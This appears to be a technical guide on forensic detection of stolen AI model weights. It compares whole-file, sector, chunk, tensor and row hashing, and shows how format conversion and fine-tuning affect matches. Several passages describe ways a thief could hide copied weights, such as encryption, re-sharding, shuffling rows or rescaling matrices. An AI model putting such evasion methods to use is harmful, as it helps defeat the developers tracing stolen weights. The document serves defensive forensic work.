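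Whole-file matching does have one advantage with large models. If a model has 30 shards and the thief changes 29 of them, the unchanged shard still matches.

### When the weights are intact but the file doesn't match

A whole-file search can miss a copy even if every weight in it is unchanged. The simplest case is an edited header. Hashing each tensor separately solves that problem, because a tensor hash leaves out the header.

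A compressed archive, such as a ZIP file, has to be unpacked before its contents can be matched. Compression changes nearly all the bytes, so hashing smaller pieces of the archive won't help. Unpacking restores the original files exactly, and their whole-file hashes match again. Most forensic software can unpack common archives, but it may not recognise formats designed for AI models. ZipNN, for example, rearranges the bytes of each number in a model before compressing them. Wang and colleagues' BitX stores only the differences between a model and a related one, so the examiner would also need the related model. If an archive stores its files without compression, their bytes stay in order, and a search for smaller pieces may find them without unpacking.

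Encryption defeats every kind of hash matching unless the thief copied a file that the developer had already encrypted. The same weights encrypted with two different keys produce unrelated bytes, so nobody can list the hashes of a thief's own encrypted copies in advance. The developer can include the hash of its own encrypted file in the reference set, although the thief can't use the weights in that file without the key. NIST considers it essentially impossible to recover encrypted data without enormous computing power, unless the encryption is faulty or someone has exposed the key.

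Investigators have a better chance of reading encrypted weights if the computer is running when they find it. A model can't normally run while its weights are encrypted, so the key or the unlocked files may be accessible. They would have to copy the files from the live system, where a write blocker won't work and the contents may change during copying.

Interrupted downloads are easier to match. If a shard is incomplete, its whole-file hash won't match, but the part that arrived is unchanged. In a safetensors file, the header comes first, so the software can find and hash every tensor that arrived in full. Shards that finished downloading will match as whole files.

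Deleted files may also be recoverable. On a traditional hard drive, a deleted file's contents usually stay in place until other data overwrites them. How easily the examiner can find them depends on the file system. NTFS, the usual one on Windows, still records many of the locations where a deleted file was stored, while FAT records only the first and Apple's APFS records none. If the examiner recovers the entire file, its hash will still match. On a solid-state drive, TRIM may already have replaced the contents with zeros, in which case there is nothing left to match.

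Without a record of the files' locations, software can look for the patterns that mark the beginning and end of a file, a technique called carving. GGUF files begin with the same four letters, but neither GGUF nor safetensors has a fixed end marker. The software would have to work out the file's length from the header and assume that the file was stored in one continuous stretch. Carving can also join pieces of different files by mistake, which would give a useless hash.

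New data often overwrites part of a deleted file. A 4.3-gigabyte shard that loses a single 4,096-byte block no longer matches its whole-file hash, even though more than a million other blocks are intact. If the lost block held the header, tensor hashing becomes difficult too, because nothing else marks where each tensor begins. Young and colleagues describe an alternative: hashing the disk's sectors without using the file system.

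## Matching disk sectors and file fragments

A drive stores data in sectors, which hold 512 bytes on older models and 4,096 on newer ones. In sector hashing, whoever has the original file cuts it into blocks of equal size, hashes each block and lists the hashes with the file's name and each block's position in it. The examiner then reads the entire suspect drive, hashes blocks of the same size and looks them up in the list. The examiner doesn't need to know where a file begins, what its name is or whether the user has deleted it.

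Garfinkel, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Using purpose-built functions and block hashes*, trace the idea of matching disk sectors to known files to a 2006 contest in recovering files from raw disk data. Simson Garfinkel searched the web for phrases from the data and found the documents they came from. He then hashed those documents in 512-byte blocks and looked for sectors with the same hashes. This identified three of the documents, including a Word file split into three fragments.

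The method works because most file systems start each file at the beginning of a sector and split files only at sector boundaries. The blocks of the original therefore line up with the sectors of the copy, even if the copy is in pieces. Very small files on NTFS are an exception, but weight files are far too large to be affected.

Blocks of 512 bytes line up with the sectors of any drive, but blocks of 4,096 bytes need only an eighth as many hashes. On a drive with 512-byte sectors, each larger block fills eight consecutive sectors, and the examiner may not know where a block starts. For example, if a partition starts at sector 63, blocks begin at sectors 63, 71 and 79, and software that counts from sector 0 will hash the end of one block together with the start of the next. Software can avoid this problem by reading 15 sectors at a time and hashing all eight groups of eight consecutive sectors.

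### Distinct blocks

A matching block is good evidence only if the block is rare. Garfinkel and colleagues call a block distinct if it "will not arise by chance more than once". If a drive contains a copy of a distinct block, the file it came from probably is or was on the drive.

There are about 10^1,233 possible 512-byte sectors, so a randomly generated one will never turn up again unless someone copies it. Only 256 sectors consist of a single repeated byte, and almost every drive contains one filled with zeros. Most real data falls in between. A photograph taken outdoors on a sunny day will contain distinct blocks, but one taken by the same camera in total darkness may not.

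Nobody can prove that a block is distinct, because that would mean checking every file in the world. Researchers instead count how often blocks recur in large collections. Young, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Distinct Sector Hashes for Target File Detection*, did this for nearly a million documents from US government websites, about three million samples of malware, and the software in NIST's library. They removed duplicate files first. For blocks of 4,096 bytes, they found:

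| Collection | Occurred once | Occurred twice | Occurred more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | 99.46% | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Malware | 89.51% | 5.79% | 4.71% |
| NIST software library | 96.00% | 2.79% | 1.21% |

These are percentages of the distinct blocks in each collection, so a block that occurs 10,000 times counts once. With 512-byte blocks, the share that occurred only once was slightly lower, at 98.93% for the documents and 88.69% for the malware.

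The most common block in every collection was all zeros. Many other common blocks held standard parts of PDF and Microsoft Office files. The malware also contained some common blocks that looked random, always at the same position in the file. These blocks came from variants of the same program, and none appeared in NIST's collection of legitimate software. A match with one of them would identify the malware's family but not the exact version. Similarly, a match with a block shared by several checkpoints of an AI model would identify the model but not the exact checkpoint.

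### Searching a drive by random samples

Reading a whole drive takes hours, but a large file occupies so many sectors that a few random ones will probably include part of it. Suppose a drive has N sectors, C of them hold blocks from the list, and the examiner reads n different sectors at random. The first sector misses with probability (N − C)/N. If it does, N − 1 sectors remain, C of which still hold listed blocks, and so on. The chance that all n sectors miss is:

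(N − C)/N × (N − 1 − C)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n + 1 − C)/(N − n + 1)

When n is much smaller than N, this is close to (1 − C/N)^n.

Young and colleagues apply the formula to 4 megabytes of known data (8,000 sectors) on a 1-terabyte drive (2 billion sectors). A million random sectors, or 0.05% of the drive, have a 98.17% chance of including at least one of the 8,000. With 500,000 sectors, the chance is 86.47%. The chance is the same whether the data is in one place or scattered around the drive. Young and colleagues estimate that most systems could read the million sectors in about 30 minutes, compared with 200 minutes for the whole drive.

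Weights are much easier to find than 4 megabytes of photographs. A model with 70 billion weights in bf16 takes up 140 gigabytes, or 3.5% of a 4-terabyte drive. If the blocks line up and all their hashes are in the list, 100 random samples have about a 97% chance of finding the model (1 − 0.965^100). A hard drive that can move to 300 random positions a second would read those samples in less than a second. Reading the whole drive at 200 megabytes a second would take five and a half hours.

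Reading 1,000 samples takes only a few seconds, so the examiner has little reason to stop at 100. The larger sample would produce about 35 matches on average, which is better evidence than a single match. The examiner could then read the sectors around each match to see how much of the model is on the disk.

Sampling also works for remnants of deleted files. If new data has overwritten 99% of the model, the remaining 1.4 gigabytes fill 0.035% of the drive, and the examiner needs about 10,000 samples for the same 97% chance. That takes around half a minute. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a smaller remnant. The calculation also doesn't cover copies with altered weights.

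### The size of the block list

Each record in Young and colleagues' database has a 16-byte MD5 hash and 8 bytes for the file and the block's position in it. Their most compact designs need just under 25 bytes per record in total. At that rate, lists for weights would have these sizes:

| Weights covered | 4,096-byte blocks | Size of list | 512-byte blocks | Size of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB | 34 million | 0.85 GB | 273 million | 6.8 GB |
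| 2 TB | 488 million | 12 GB | 3.9 billion | 98 GB |

Two terabytes can hold 14 full checkpoints of the 140-gigabyte model. Using SHA-256 instead of MD5 would add 16 bytes to each record. With 4,096-byte blocks, the list would then take up about 1.4 gigabytes for one checkpoint and 20 gigabytes for the full two terabytes.

These sizes are manageable, but the database also has to be fast. In 2012, general-purpose databases handled fewer than 1,000 lookups a second when they held a billion hashes. Young and colleagues built a specialized database that checked a Bloom filter first, and on a laptop it could reject about 115,000 unlisted hashes a second. It handled only about 3,700 listed hashes a second, because it had to fetch each record. At that speed, looking up every block of a complete 140-gigabyte copy would take about two and a half hours, but an examiner could stop long before then.

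A developer could also list only one block in every thousand. An intact copy would still produce about 34,000 matches if the examiner read the entire drive. But the shorter list would work badly with random sampling, because each sampled block would be a thousand times less likely to be on the list.

Young and colleagues expected the size of block databases to limit their use. They thought the method would appeal mainly to large organisations looking for stray copies of their own files, rather than to people who rely on a database from a vendor or the government. An AI developer looking for its own weights is much like those large organisations.

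### False matches in the 2015 trial

Early tests of sector hashing searched for only a few files at a time. In *Hash-Based Carving*, Garfinkel and McCarrin (2015) searched for about a million. They used a 13-gigabyte disk image from a fictional case, in which the computer's owner collected pictures of cats. They searched it for hashes from 88 cat photos and videos, which stood in for illegal images, and from 909,815 government documents. They expected that finding one distinct block from a file would show that the file was on the drive.

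The search found nearly all the cat files, some more than once. It also found four of the government files, which were on the drive. But it matched another 677 blocks that each seemed distinct and came from documents that could not have been on the drive.

The blocks had seemed distinct only because the collection was too small. Many came from Microsoft Office files, which can contain long tables of consecutive numbers. The starting number depends on where a picture or other object sits in the file. Any two Office files are unlikely to share a block of these numbers, but in a collection of thousands, some will. Other false matches came from repeated values, and some PDFs shared blocks with the Courier fonts that come with Windows.

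Garfinkel and McCarrin call these blocks non-probative, because finding one does not show that a particular file was present. They wrote simple tests to remove them. One looks for rising sequences of numbers, another rejects a block if at least three quarters of it is blank space, and a third rejects a block if any of its 1,024 four-byte values appears more than 256 times. These tests caught 600 of the 677 false matches. They also rejected 126 of the 21,469 matching blocks from files that were on the drive, a small loss when most files have many other blocks. A single test for low entropy, or overly predictable data, did about as well.

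The researchers then used two algorithms to work out which files were present. HASH-SETS calculates the share of each file's blocks found anywhere on the drive. It is fast, but it doesn't show where the file is, and a file made mostly of common blocks can get a high score by chance.

HASH-RUNS also checks the order of the blocks. It sorts the matches by their position on the drive and looks for runs where the position in the file increases in step. One cat video appeared as a run of 3,059 blocks in order, starting at sector 3,532,519. The algorithm can discard isolated matches that are out of order.

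In *Improving sector hash carving*, a 2015 thesis from the same group, Gutierrez-Villarreal measured the effect of such tests on a drive from a research collection. Plain matching had a false-positive rate of 2.05%, and the tests reduced it to 0.98%. Just 50 blocks accounted for half of all matches, and most of those blocks held a single repeated value, a repeating pattern or part of a font.

### Shared blocks in weight files

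None of these studies tested weight files, but most blocks of trained weights are probably distinct. A 4,096-byte block holds 2,048 bf16 numbers. Even if each byte carried only 2 bits of unpredictable information, the block would have 8,192 bits, far too many for two separately trained models to produce the same block by chance.

Some parts of a weight file are more predictable. Blocks from a safetensors header can match between unrelated models, as can hashes of a file's first 4,096 bytes. Blocks of zeros can also match. The padding between tensors in a GGUF file is too short to fill a block, but a developer may round up the size of a model's word table by adding unused rows. If those rows contain only zeros, so will the blocks inside them.

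Tensors with a single repeated value are also likely to recur. Normalisation tensors, which rescale the numbers passing through a layer, usually start training with every value set to 1. Because bf16 values are coarsely spaced, a small change during training can round back to 1, and many values may still be 1 when training ends. Some older weight files also include computed tables, such as the masks that control which earlier words a model can use, and these are identical in all models of the same design.

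Garfinkel and McCarrin's tests would catch most blocks of zeros and ones, but not blocks from a public model. If a developer starts from an open model and leaves some of its tensors unchanged, thousands of people may lawfully have the same blocks on their drives. These blocks look random, so they pass every test for predictable data, and they form long runs in the right order, so HASH-RUNS would report them as high-confidence matches. Such sharing is common enough that Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* lists checkpoints with common layers among the main cases where its storage system saves space.

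The developer therefore needs to compare its list with open models before using it. It can load the list, run the open models through the same hashing software, and delete or mark every entry that matches, without building a database of every public model's blocks. It should begin with the models it built on and the most popular ones.

### Why re-sharding breaks fixed blocks

Sector hashing can find a fragment of a file when the rest is missing, but it depends on where the file's blocks begin. Young and colleagues acknowledged that someone could defeat it by adding or removing meaningless data to shift the rest of the file, but argued that encrypting the drive would be easier and that many people didn't bother to do even that. An ordinary change to weight files, however, can cause the same shift by accident.

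For example, Hugging Face user iankronquist describes a real file with a 38,613-byte header in *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*. Another 8 bytes store the header's length, so the weights start at byte 38,621. The last tensor, lm_head.weight, starts 3,087,428,608 bytes later, at byte 3,087,467,229.

Suppose someone re-shards the model and puts this tensor in a file of its own. Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, part of the format's source code, pads the header with spaces until its length is a multiple of 8 bytes. For this one tensor, the header would be 120 bytes long, so the weights would start at byte 128.

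| | Original file | New shard |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor starts at byte | 3,087,467,229 | 128 |
| Distance from the last block boundary | 733 bytes | 128 bytes |
| First full block covers these bytes of the tensor | 3,363 to 7,458 | 3,968 to 8,063 |

The first full block in the new shard begins 605 bytes later in the tensor than in the original, and every later block is off by the same amount. None of the tensor's roughly 114,000 blocks will match, even though every weight is the same. Hashing overlapping groups of sectors doesn't help, because 605 is not a multiple of the 512-byte sector size.

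The blocks would match only if the tensor had moved by a multiple of 4,096 bytes. If the lengths of both headers and of the tensors before the one that moved are all multiples of 8, this happens by chance about once in 512 times. It could never happen in the example, because the original tensor starts at an odd-numbered byte and the software would always place the new one at an even-numbered byte.

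An examiner can still find the blocks by checking every starting point. *A Low-bandwidth Network File System*, by Muthitacharoen, Chen and Mazières, describes how rsync does this when copying files between computers. One computer hashes its file in fixed blocks, and the other hashes its own version at every byte offset and looks for matches. In a forensic search, the developer's list would supply the fixed blocks, and the examiner would check every offset on the drive.

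Hashing a block at every byte offset of a 4-terabyte drive would take about 4 trillion lookups. Garfinkel and McCarrin's database could do roughly 100,000 a second on a laptop, so the search would last more than a year. Random sampling would make it practical. The examiner would read 8,191 consecutive bytes at each of 100 random places and hash all 4,096 possible blocks in each. Any stretch of that length from inside an unchanged tensor contains one complete block from the original file. The search would need 409,600 lookups, which would take about four seconds, and would have about a 97% chance of finding a 140-gigabyte model on the drive. The method is untested, but the calculation suggests that re-sharding alone would not hide a model from a list of fixed blocks.

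### Content-defined chunking

Another solution, called content-defined chunking, is to cut files at places that depend on the data instead of the distance from the start of the file. Muthitacharoen and colleagues used it to avoid sending the same data twice over slow networks. With fixed blocks, inserting one byte at the start of a file changes every block, so the whole file has to be sent again.

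Their software calculates a short hash of every 48-byte stretch of the file. It uses a rolling hash, which it can update with little computation as it moves along by one byte. Wherever the last 13 bits of this hash equal a chosen value, the software ends the current piece, or chunk, and starts a new one. This happens about once in every 2^13 = 8,192 positions, so chunks average about 8 kilobytes. The software then identifies each chunk with a cryptographic hash.

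Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* describes a version with larger chunks, which the site uses for model files. The rolling hash, h, is a 64-bit number that starts at 0. For each byte b, the software looks up a fixed 64-bit number, T[b], in a table with 256 entries, and calculates:

new h = 2h + T[b], keeping only the last 64 bits

If the first 16 bits of h are all 0, the chunk ends there and h resets to 0. For random data, the chance of this at any given byte is 1 in 65,536 (2^16). Each step doubles the contribution of all earlier bytes, so after 64 steps a byte's contribution has moved entirely out of the 64-bit number. Only the last 64 bytes therefore affect whether a chunk ends at a particular point. Chunks must also be at least 8 KiB (8,192 bytes) long, unless the file ends first, and the software ends any chunk that reaches 128 KiB.

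In the re-sharding example, the first chunk of the new shard starts with a different header, so it won't match the original. But when the software reaches a stretch of 64 bytes that ended a chunk in the original file, it will usually end a chunk there too. After that boundary, both files have the same bytes, so all their chunks match until the end of the tensor. The length limits can delay this. In random data, about 15% of chunks reach the upper limit, and where they end depends on where they started. Even so, of the tensor's roughly 7,000 chunks, only a few near its ends should change. The next section covers how often chunks match in real collections of models.

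The developer and the examiner have to use the same table and limits, or their chunks will end in different places. IETF's *XET* (2026), a draft standard, specifies a default set of methods, including the cryptographic hash BLAKE3 for identifying chunks. A reference set that followed the draft would be compatible with other software that does.

Chunk lists are also short. A 140-gigabyte model split into chunks averaging 64 KiB has about 2.1 million chunks. With a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte location for each chunk, the list would take up 85 megabytes. A list for 2 terabytes of weights would take up about 1.2 gigabytes.

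The larger chunks are a disadvantage on damaged drives. If new data overwrites 4,096 bytes of a deleted file, the examiner loses one block when using fixed blocks, but an entire chunk, which may be 30 times as long, when using chunks. A chunk may also be split between two fragments of a file, in which case the examiner has to join the fragments before hashing it. Random samples have to be longer too, because the software must find a chunk boundary and then read a complete chunk.

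Tensors full of zeros remain a problem. In a long run of identical bytes, the rolling hash settles on a single value, so the software ends every chunk at either the minimum or the maximum size. All the full chunks inside the run are identical, and any other model with a long run of zeros will contain them too. The developer should remove these chunks from the list, along with any that occur in open models.

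A list of fixed blocks and a list of chunks for a 140-gigabyte model together take up less than a gigabyte, so a developer can easily supply both. Examiners can then use the blocks for damaged files and the chunks for rearranged files.

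## Re-sharding and format conversion

Re-sharding moves a model's tensors between files without changing the weights. Content-defined chunks can still match afterwards, but hashing each tensor separately is simpler. This is possible because the header of a weight file gives the start and end of every tensor. If the developer and the examiner both hash by tensor, it doesn't matter which file a tensor is in.

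A toy model has four tensors, each holding one byte (the character 1, 2, 3 or 4). The developer saved it as two shards, and someone else later split it into three.

| Tensor | Data | SHA-256 hash begins | Original file | New file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word table | 1 | 6b86b273 | Shard 1 of 2 | Shard 1 of 3 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | d4735e3a | Shard 1 of 2 | Shard 2 of 3 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 4e074085 | Shard 2 of 2 | Shard 2 of 3 |
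| Output | 4 | 4b227777 | Shard 2 of 2 | Shard 3 of 3 |

None of the new shards contains the same tensors as an original one, so all three file hashes are new. The tensor hashes are unchanged. An examiner with only the developer's two file hashes would find nothing, but one with the four tensor hashes would find the whole model. Unlike the single-byte tensors in this example, most tensors in a real model are megabytes long, so they are very unlikely to appear in unrelated files.

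### Hashing a model tensor by tensor

The procedure has four steps:

1. Read the file's header and note where each tensor's data begins and ends.
2. Hash the bytes of each tensor, leaving out the header and any padding.
3. Look up each tensor hash in the reference set.
4. After doing this for every shard, sort all the tensor hashes, remove repeats and hash the sorted list. This gives one value for the whole model.

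In the toy model, the sorted list runs from 4b227777 to d4735e3a whether the tensors come from two files or three, so the value for the whole model is the same in both cases.

Sorting tensors by hash is safer than sorting them by name or keeping the file's order. *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan et al., 2026) found that many models on Hugging Face have non-standard tensor names or store their tensors alphabetically. Names also change between formats. For example, the first layer's query matrix is usually "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight" in safetensors and "blk.0.attn_q.weight" in GGUF.

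The hash should also exclude the tensor's shape. GGUF lists dimensions in the opposite order from safetensors, so a 49,152 by 576 word table is listed as 576 by 49,152, even though its bytes are in the same order.

The value for the whole model is convenient for confirming a complete copy, but it changes if anyone alters, adds or removes a single tensor. A search should therefore rely on the individual tensor hashes, which take up little space. The hashes for 1,000 checkpoints, each with 1,000 tensors, fill about 32 megabytes.

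Tensor hashing needs software that can read each file format. Loading an older PyTorch file in the usual way can run code hidden inside it, so an examiner should use a program that reads the tensors without running any code from the file.

Some tools produce a fingerprint from the header alone, without reading the weights. *weight-inspect*, by las7, hashes the names, shapes and number types of a model's tensors. This is fast and could help an examiner choose which files to look at first, but it can't show that two models have the same weights. OpenLLaMA, for instance, has the same tensor shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

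### gguf-hash, a working tool

In July 2024, the llama.cpp project accepted *gguf-hash* (2024), a tensor-hashing tool by the pseudonymous programmer mofosyne. In the note submitted with it, mofosyne explained that ordinary programs such as sha256sum hash entire files. Their hashes change when someone edits a file's descriptive fields, for instance to correct the licence or the chat template, so they aren't much use for checking whether the weights are still intact.

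The tool therefore hashes only the tensor data. It prints one hash for each tensor and another for all of them together. A user can check the combined hash first and, if it doesn't match, use the individual hashes to find which tensors differ. An investigator looks for matches instead, because one matching tensor may matter more than hundreds that differ.

The source code in Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp* shows two limits for forensic work. The program reads one GGUF file at a time, so it doesn't give a combined hash for a model split into several shards. It also processes tensors in file order, so the same tensors in a different order produce a different combined hash. Another program, gguf-checksum, avoids the ordering problem by sorting the contents first, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*.

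gguf-hash can check a file against a saved list, but it looks up each entry by file name and tensor name before comparing the hashes. If a thief renames the file, the program reports every tensor as "Not Found". An examiner would have to take the printed hashes and search the reference set for those values instead.

The default hash function in *llama-gguf-hash* is also unsuitable. According to the tool's instructions, it is 64-bit xxHash, which is fast but not cryptographic, so someone could deliberately create two tensors with the same hash. An investigator should choose SHA-256, which the tool supports as an option.

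### Conversions that break tensor hashes

Some converters rearrange or rewrite the numbers inside a tensor, which changes its hash even if the model behaves exactly as before. The developer and the examiner can often restore the match by converting every tensor to the same standard layout, called a canonical form, before hashing it. The developer can also convert the original weights in all the usual ways and add the resulting hashes to the reference set.

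**Reordering rows.** When converting Llama-family models from Hugging Face's layout to GGUF, the usual converter reorders the rows of the query and key matrices, which help the model relate words to one another. Each matrix consists of several groups of rows, called heads, and the converter interleaves the two halves of each head. If a head had eight rows, their new order would be 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8. Bin Adil and Aamir encountered this problem while building a tool that identifies a model's parent from samples of its weights (*modelDNA*, 2026). Because the rule is fixed, the examiner can reverse the reordering, or the developer can list the hashes for both orders.

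Even without a canonical form, tensor hashes should still match most of a model's weights after conversion to GGUF in bf16. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 291 tensors. The conversion reorders the rows of the 64 query and key matrices and rewrites the 65 small normalisation tensors as 32-bit numbers. The other 162 tensors, which hold about 92% of the weights, should keep the same bytes and therefore the same hashes.

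A thief could also shuffle the rows of some matrices at random, and the model will still work if the columns of the next matrix are put in the same order. There are far too many possible orders to list, but each row is unchanged, so the examiner can hash each row separately. A model with 70 billion weights and 8,192 weights per row has about 8.5 million rows, whose hashes would fill 273 megabytes. If the thief has shuffled the columns too, the examiner can sort the numbers within each row before hashing it. A sorted row of several thousand trained weights should still be distinctive.

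**Transposing** a matrix turns its rows into columns. If the matrix has two rows, 1 2 3 and 4 5 6, the file holds 1 2 3 4 5 6 before transposing and 1 4 2 5 3 6 after. This happens in ordinary use because PyTorch and Flax, two libraries for building models, store many matrices in opposite orientations. Listing a hash for each orientation in the reference set fully restores the match.

**Fusing and splitting.** Some programs join a layer's query, key and value matrices into one tensor to make the model run faster. In Llama 3.1 8B, these matrices take up 33,554,432, 8,388,608 and 8,388,608 bytes in bf16. If the program places them end to end, the examiner can use the lengths in the reference set to cut the fused tensor in the right places, and all three hashes will match. Content-defined chunks will also match, even if the examiner doesn't know the lengths.

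Other programs interleave the three matrices head by head. The examiner then has to know the interleaving rule to separate them, although row hashes would match without it. The same methods work when someone splits a tensor that the developer stored in fused form, since the developer can list hashes of the separate parts.

**Slicing for parallel hardware.** A large model may need several processors, each holding a slice of every large matrix. Companies sometimes save the slices in separate files. Meta released the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model in eight files, each with an eighth of most of its tensors, and people who converted it to Hugging Face's layout had to join the slices. An examiner who finds all eight files can do the same to restore the original tensors. A drive from one server might hold only some of them, so the developer should also list hashes of the slices. Dividing each tensor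 in two, four and eight adds only 14 hashes per tensor.

Without those hashes, how well a slice matches depends on the direction of the cut. A slice of complete rows is one continuous stretch of the original tensor, so most of its chunks will match. A slice of columns contains a short piece of every row. If the rows are 4,096 weights long, each piece in an eight-way split is only 1,024 bytes, which is too short to contain a chunk or a 4,096-byte block from the original.

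**Changing the number type.** Converting bf16 to 32-bit numbers adds 16 zero bits to each weight. Removing those bits restores the original bytes, so a canonical form works. Converting 32-bit numbers to bf16 permanently discards information, but the developer can round the original weights the same way and hash the result. The rounding rule has to match because some programs round to the nearest value and others cut off the extra bits.

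Float16, another common 16-bit format, causes more trouble. It has more mantissa bits than bf16 but fewer exponent bits, so it can represent most bf16 weights exactly but changes some with magnitudes below about 0.0000076. If a tensor's weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 2 in 10,000 will change. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would have roughly 3,400 changed values, and converting it back to bf16 would not restore the original hash. The developer can avoid this problem by hashing a float16 version in advance.

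Canonical forms only work for changes that somebody has anticipated. In many models, a thief could double every number in one matrix and halve every number in the next without affecting the output, but the hashes of both matrices would change. An examiner could write software to undo this trick, but the thief could then use a different one.

### File, layer, tensor and chunk matching compared

The best data on how these units compare comes from research on saving storage space. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates from their 1,742 Hugging Face repositories, which held 20.16 terabytes, at four levels: whole files, layers, tensors and content-defined chunks. At each level, they kept one copy of each distinct piece and measured how many bytes they could delete. The sample contained 563 models based on Qwen2.5, 529 on Mistral 7B, 480 on Llama 3.1 8B and 170 on two smaller families.

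The 2026 version of the study used a larger sample of 3,048 repositories, with 43.19 terabytes of data. It left out repositories that contained only adapters.

| Unit | Bytes removed, 1,742 repositories | Different hashes | Bytes removed, 3,048 repositories | Different hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 3.8% | 5,683 | 3.2% | 12,465 |
| Layer | 7.5% | 63,878 | 5.4% | 96,643 |
| Tensor | 11.1% | 452,109 | 8.3% | 923,384 |
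| Chunk | 12.1% | 221,818,920 | 14.8% | 520,551,953 |

Hashing smaller units finds more duplicates because a change prevents less of the unchanged data from matching. A layer contains several tensors, and if fine-tuning alters one of them, the layer's hash changes but the hashes of the other tensors still match.

In the first sample, tensor hashing found 92% as many duplicate bytes as chunking, with about one five-hundredth as many hashes. The researchers found that most of the duplicate chunks were parts of tensors. In the larger sample, however, tensor hashing found only 56% as many duplicate bytes as chunking.

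Enlarged word tables may explain the gap between the methods. On one randomly chosen repository, the methods gave nearly the same results except in the word table, probably because someone had added new words to the model. The old rows were unchanged, so many of their chunks matched, but the longer table had a new tensor hash. Enlarged tables may have been more common in the second sample, which had a different mix of models, though Wang and colleagues don't say why the gap grew. Row hashes should catch these cases too.

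Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid chunking. In the first study, chunking ran at 52 megabytes a second and tensor hashing at 1,350. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 45 minutes to chunk but less than two minutes to hash by tensor. In the second study, on a larger server, chunking reached 2,560 megabytes a second, which is faster than most drives can read data.

The number of hashes matters more, especially for a public set of open models. Wang and colleagues estimated that, for the 17 petabytes of models on Hugging Face in 2024, an index of tensors would take up 22 gigabytes and an index of chunks 12.5 terabytes. A sensible reference set would list both tensors and chunks for the stolen model but only tensors for the open ones.

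In *TensorDex* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the larger sample with 2,890 models. Removing duplicate tensors cut the number of tensors by 23%, from 961,509 to 741,689, but cut the total size by only 11%, from 44.86 to 40.11 terabytes, because the duplicates were small. They averaged about 22 megabytes, compared with 54 megabytes for the tensors that remained. Small tensors are more likely to match, and some of them, such as normalisation tensors full of ones, are weak evidence of where a model came from.

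### Why these percentages are not detection rates

To estimate the chance of catching a thief, an investigator needs to know how many copies and derivatives have at least one useful match. The tensor and chunk percentages don't measure this, and neither do the figures for whole files.

Suppose 100 people fine-tune a 16-gigabyte model, and each leaves one 34-megabyte matrix unchanged. Removing duplicate tensors from the original and the 100 derivatives would save only 0.2% of the storage. But a search for that matrix's hash would find all 100 derivatives, because one distinctive tensor is enough to identify the model.

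Deduplication percentages can also make detection look easier than it is. If a tenth of the models in a collection were exact copies and the rest had nothing in common, tensor hashing would remove about 10% of the bytes without finding any altered models. Hugging Face's duplicates include many exact re-uploads, as well as tensors that appear several times within one repository.

None of the three papers reports how many derivatives kept at least one distinctive tensor from their parent. Researchers could measure this with public models by hashing the tensors of a well-known model, removing any that also appear in unrelated models, and counting how many of the model's known derivatives still contain at least one of the rest. The result would depend mainly on how many tensors people leave unchanged when they fine-tune a model.

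## Fine-tuning and the stored values it changes

Fine-tuning often leaves many of a model's stored values exactly the same. The training software usually calculates an adjustment for nearly every weight at every step, but bf16 numbers are too coarsely spaced to record small adjustments. If every stored value changed, no hash of a tensor, chunk or block could link a fine-tuned copy to its original.

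### How rounding cancels small updates

A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits, so the gap between a weight w and the next bf16 number is between |w|/256 and |w|/128, depending on where w falls between two powers of two. Software rounds each result to the nearest bf16 number, so an update smaller than half a gap has no effect. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), a study of robot-control models, states that updates smaller than |w|/512 are always lost and that updates of up to |w|/256 are lost for some weights.

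A weight of about 0.01 is stored in bf16 as 0.01000977, and the next number up is 0.01007080. The gap is 0.00006104, so an update has to be more than about 0.0000305 for the result to round up to the next number. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Adding it gives 0.01001277, which rounds back to 0.01000977, so the stored value doesn't change.

The effect of further updates depends on how the training software stores the weights. Many programs keep a more precise 32-bit "master copy", where small updates add up, and round it to bf16 only to run or save the model. In this example, 11 updates in the same direction would change the stored bf16 value, but updates in opposite directions would partly cancel. Without a master copy, the software rounds away each update, so the stored value never changes, however long training lasts.

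The size of the updates depends mainly on the learning rate, a number that the person training the model chooses. Adam, the usual training method, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, the slopes that determine which way each weight moves. A typical update is therefore about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradients are large or small.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured the effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients were not zero. At that learning rate, a single update is usually too small to change a weight above about 0.00077, and roughly 95% to 98% of the models' weights were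 larger than that. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Supervised fine-tuning generally uses higher rates, so it changes more values.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a model with 30 billion weights. Only about 0.6% of its bf16 values changed at each step, compared with more than 99% of the values in the 32-bit master copy. If someone saved a fine-tuned model in 32-bit form, almost none of its values would match the original until an examiner rounded them to bf16.

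### How many values stay the same

A finished model has been through hundreds or thousands of steps, so many more of its values will have changed than in a single step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, made 15 comparisons of models before and after training, most of them using published models. They counted a value as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.1%. Since neighbouring bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, only values with identical bits pass this test. These are some of the results:

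| Before training | After training | Type of training | Values unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Supervised | 18.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | Reinforcement | 36.3% |
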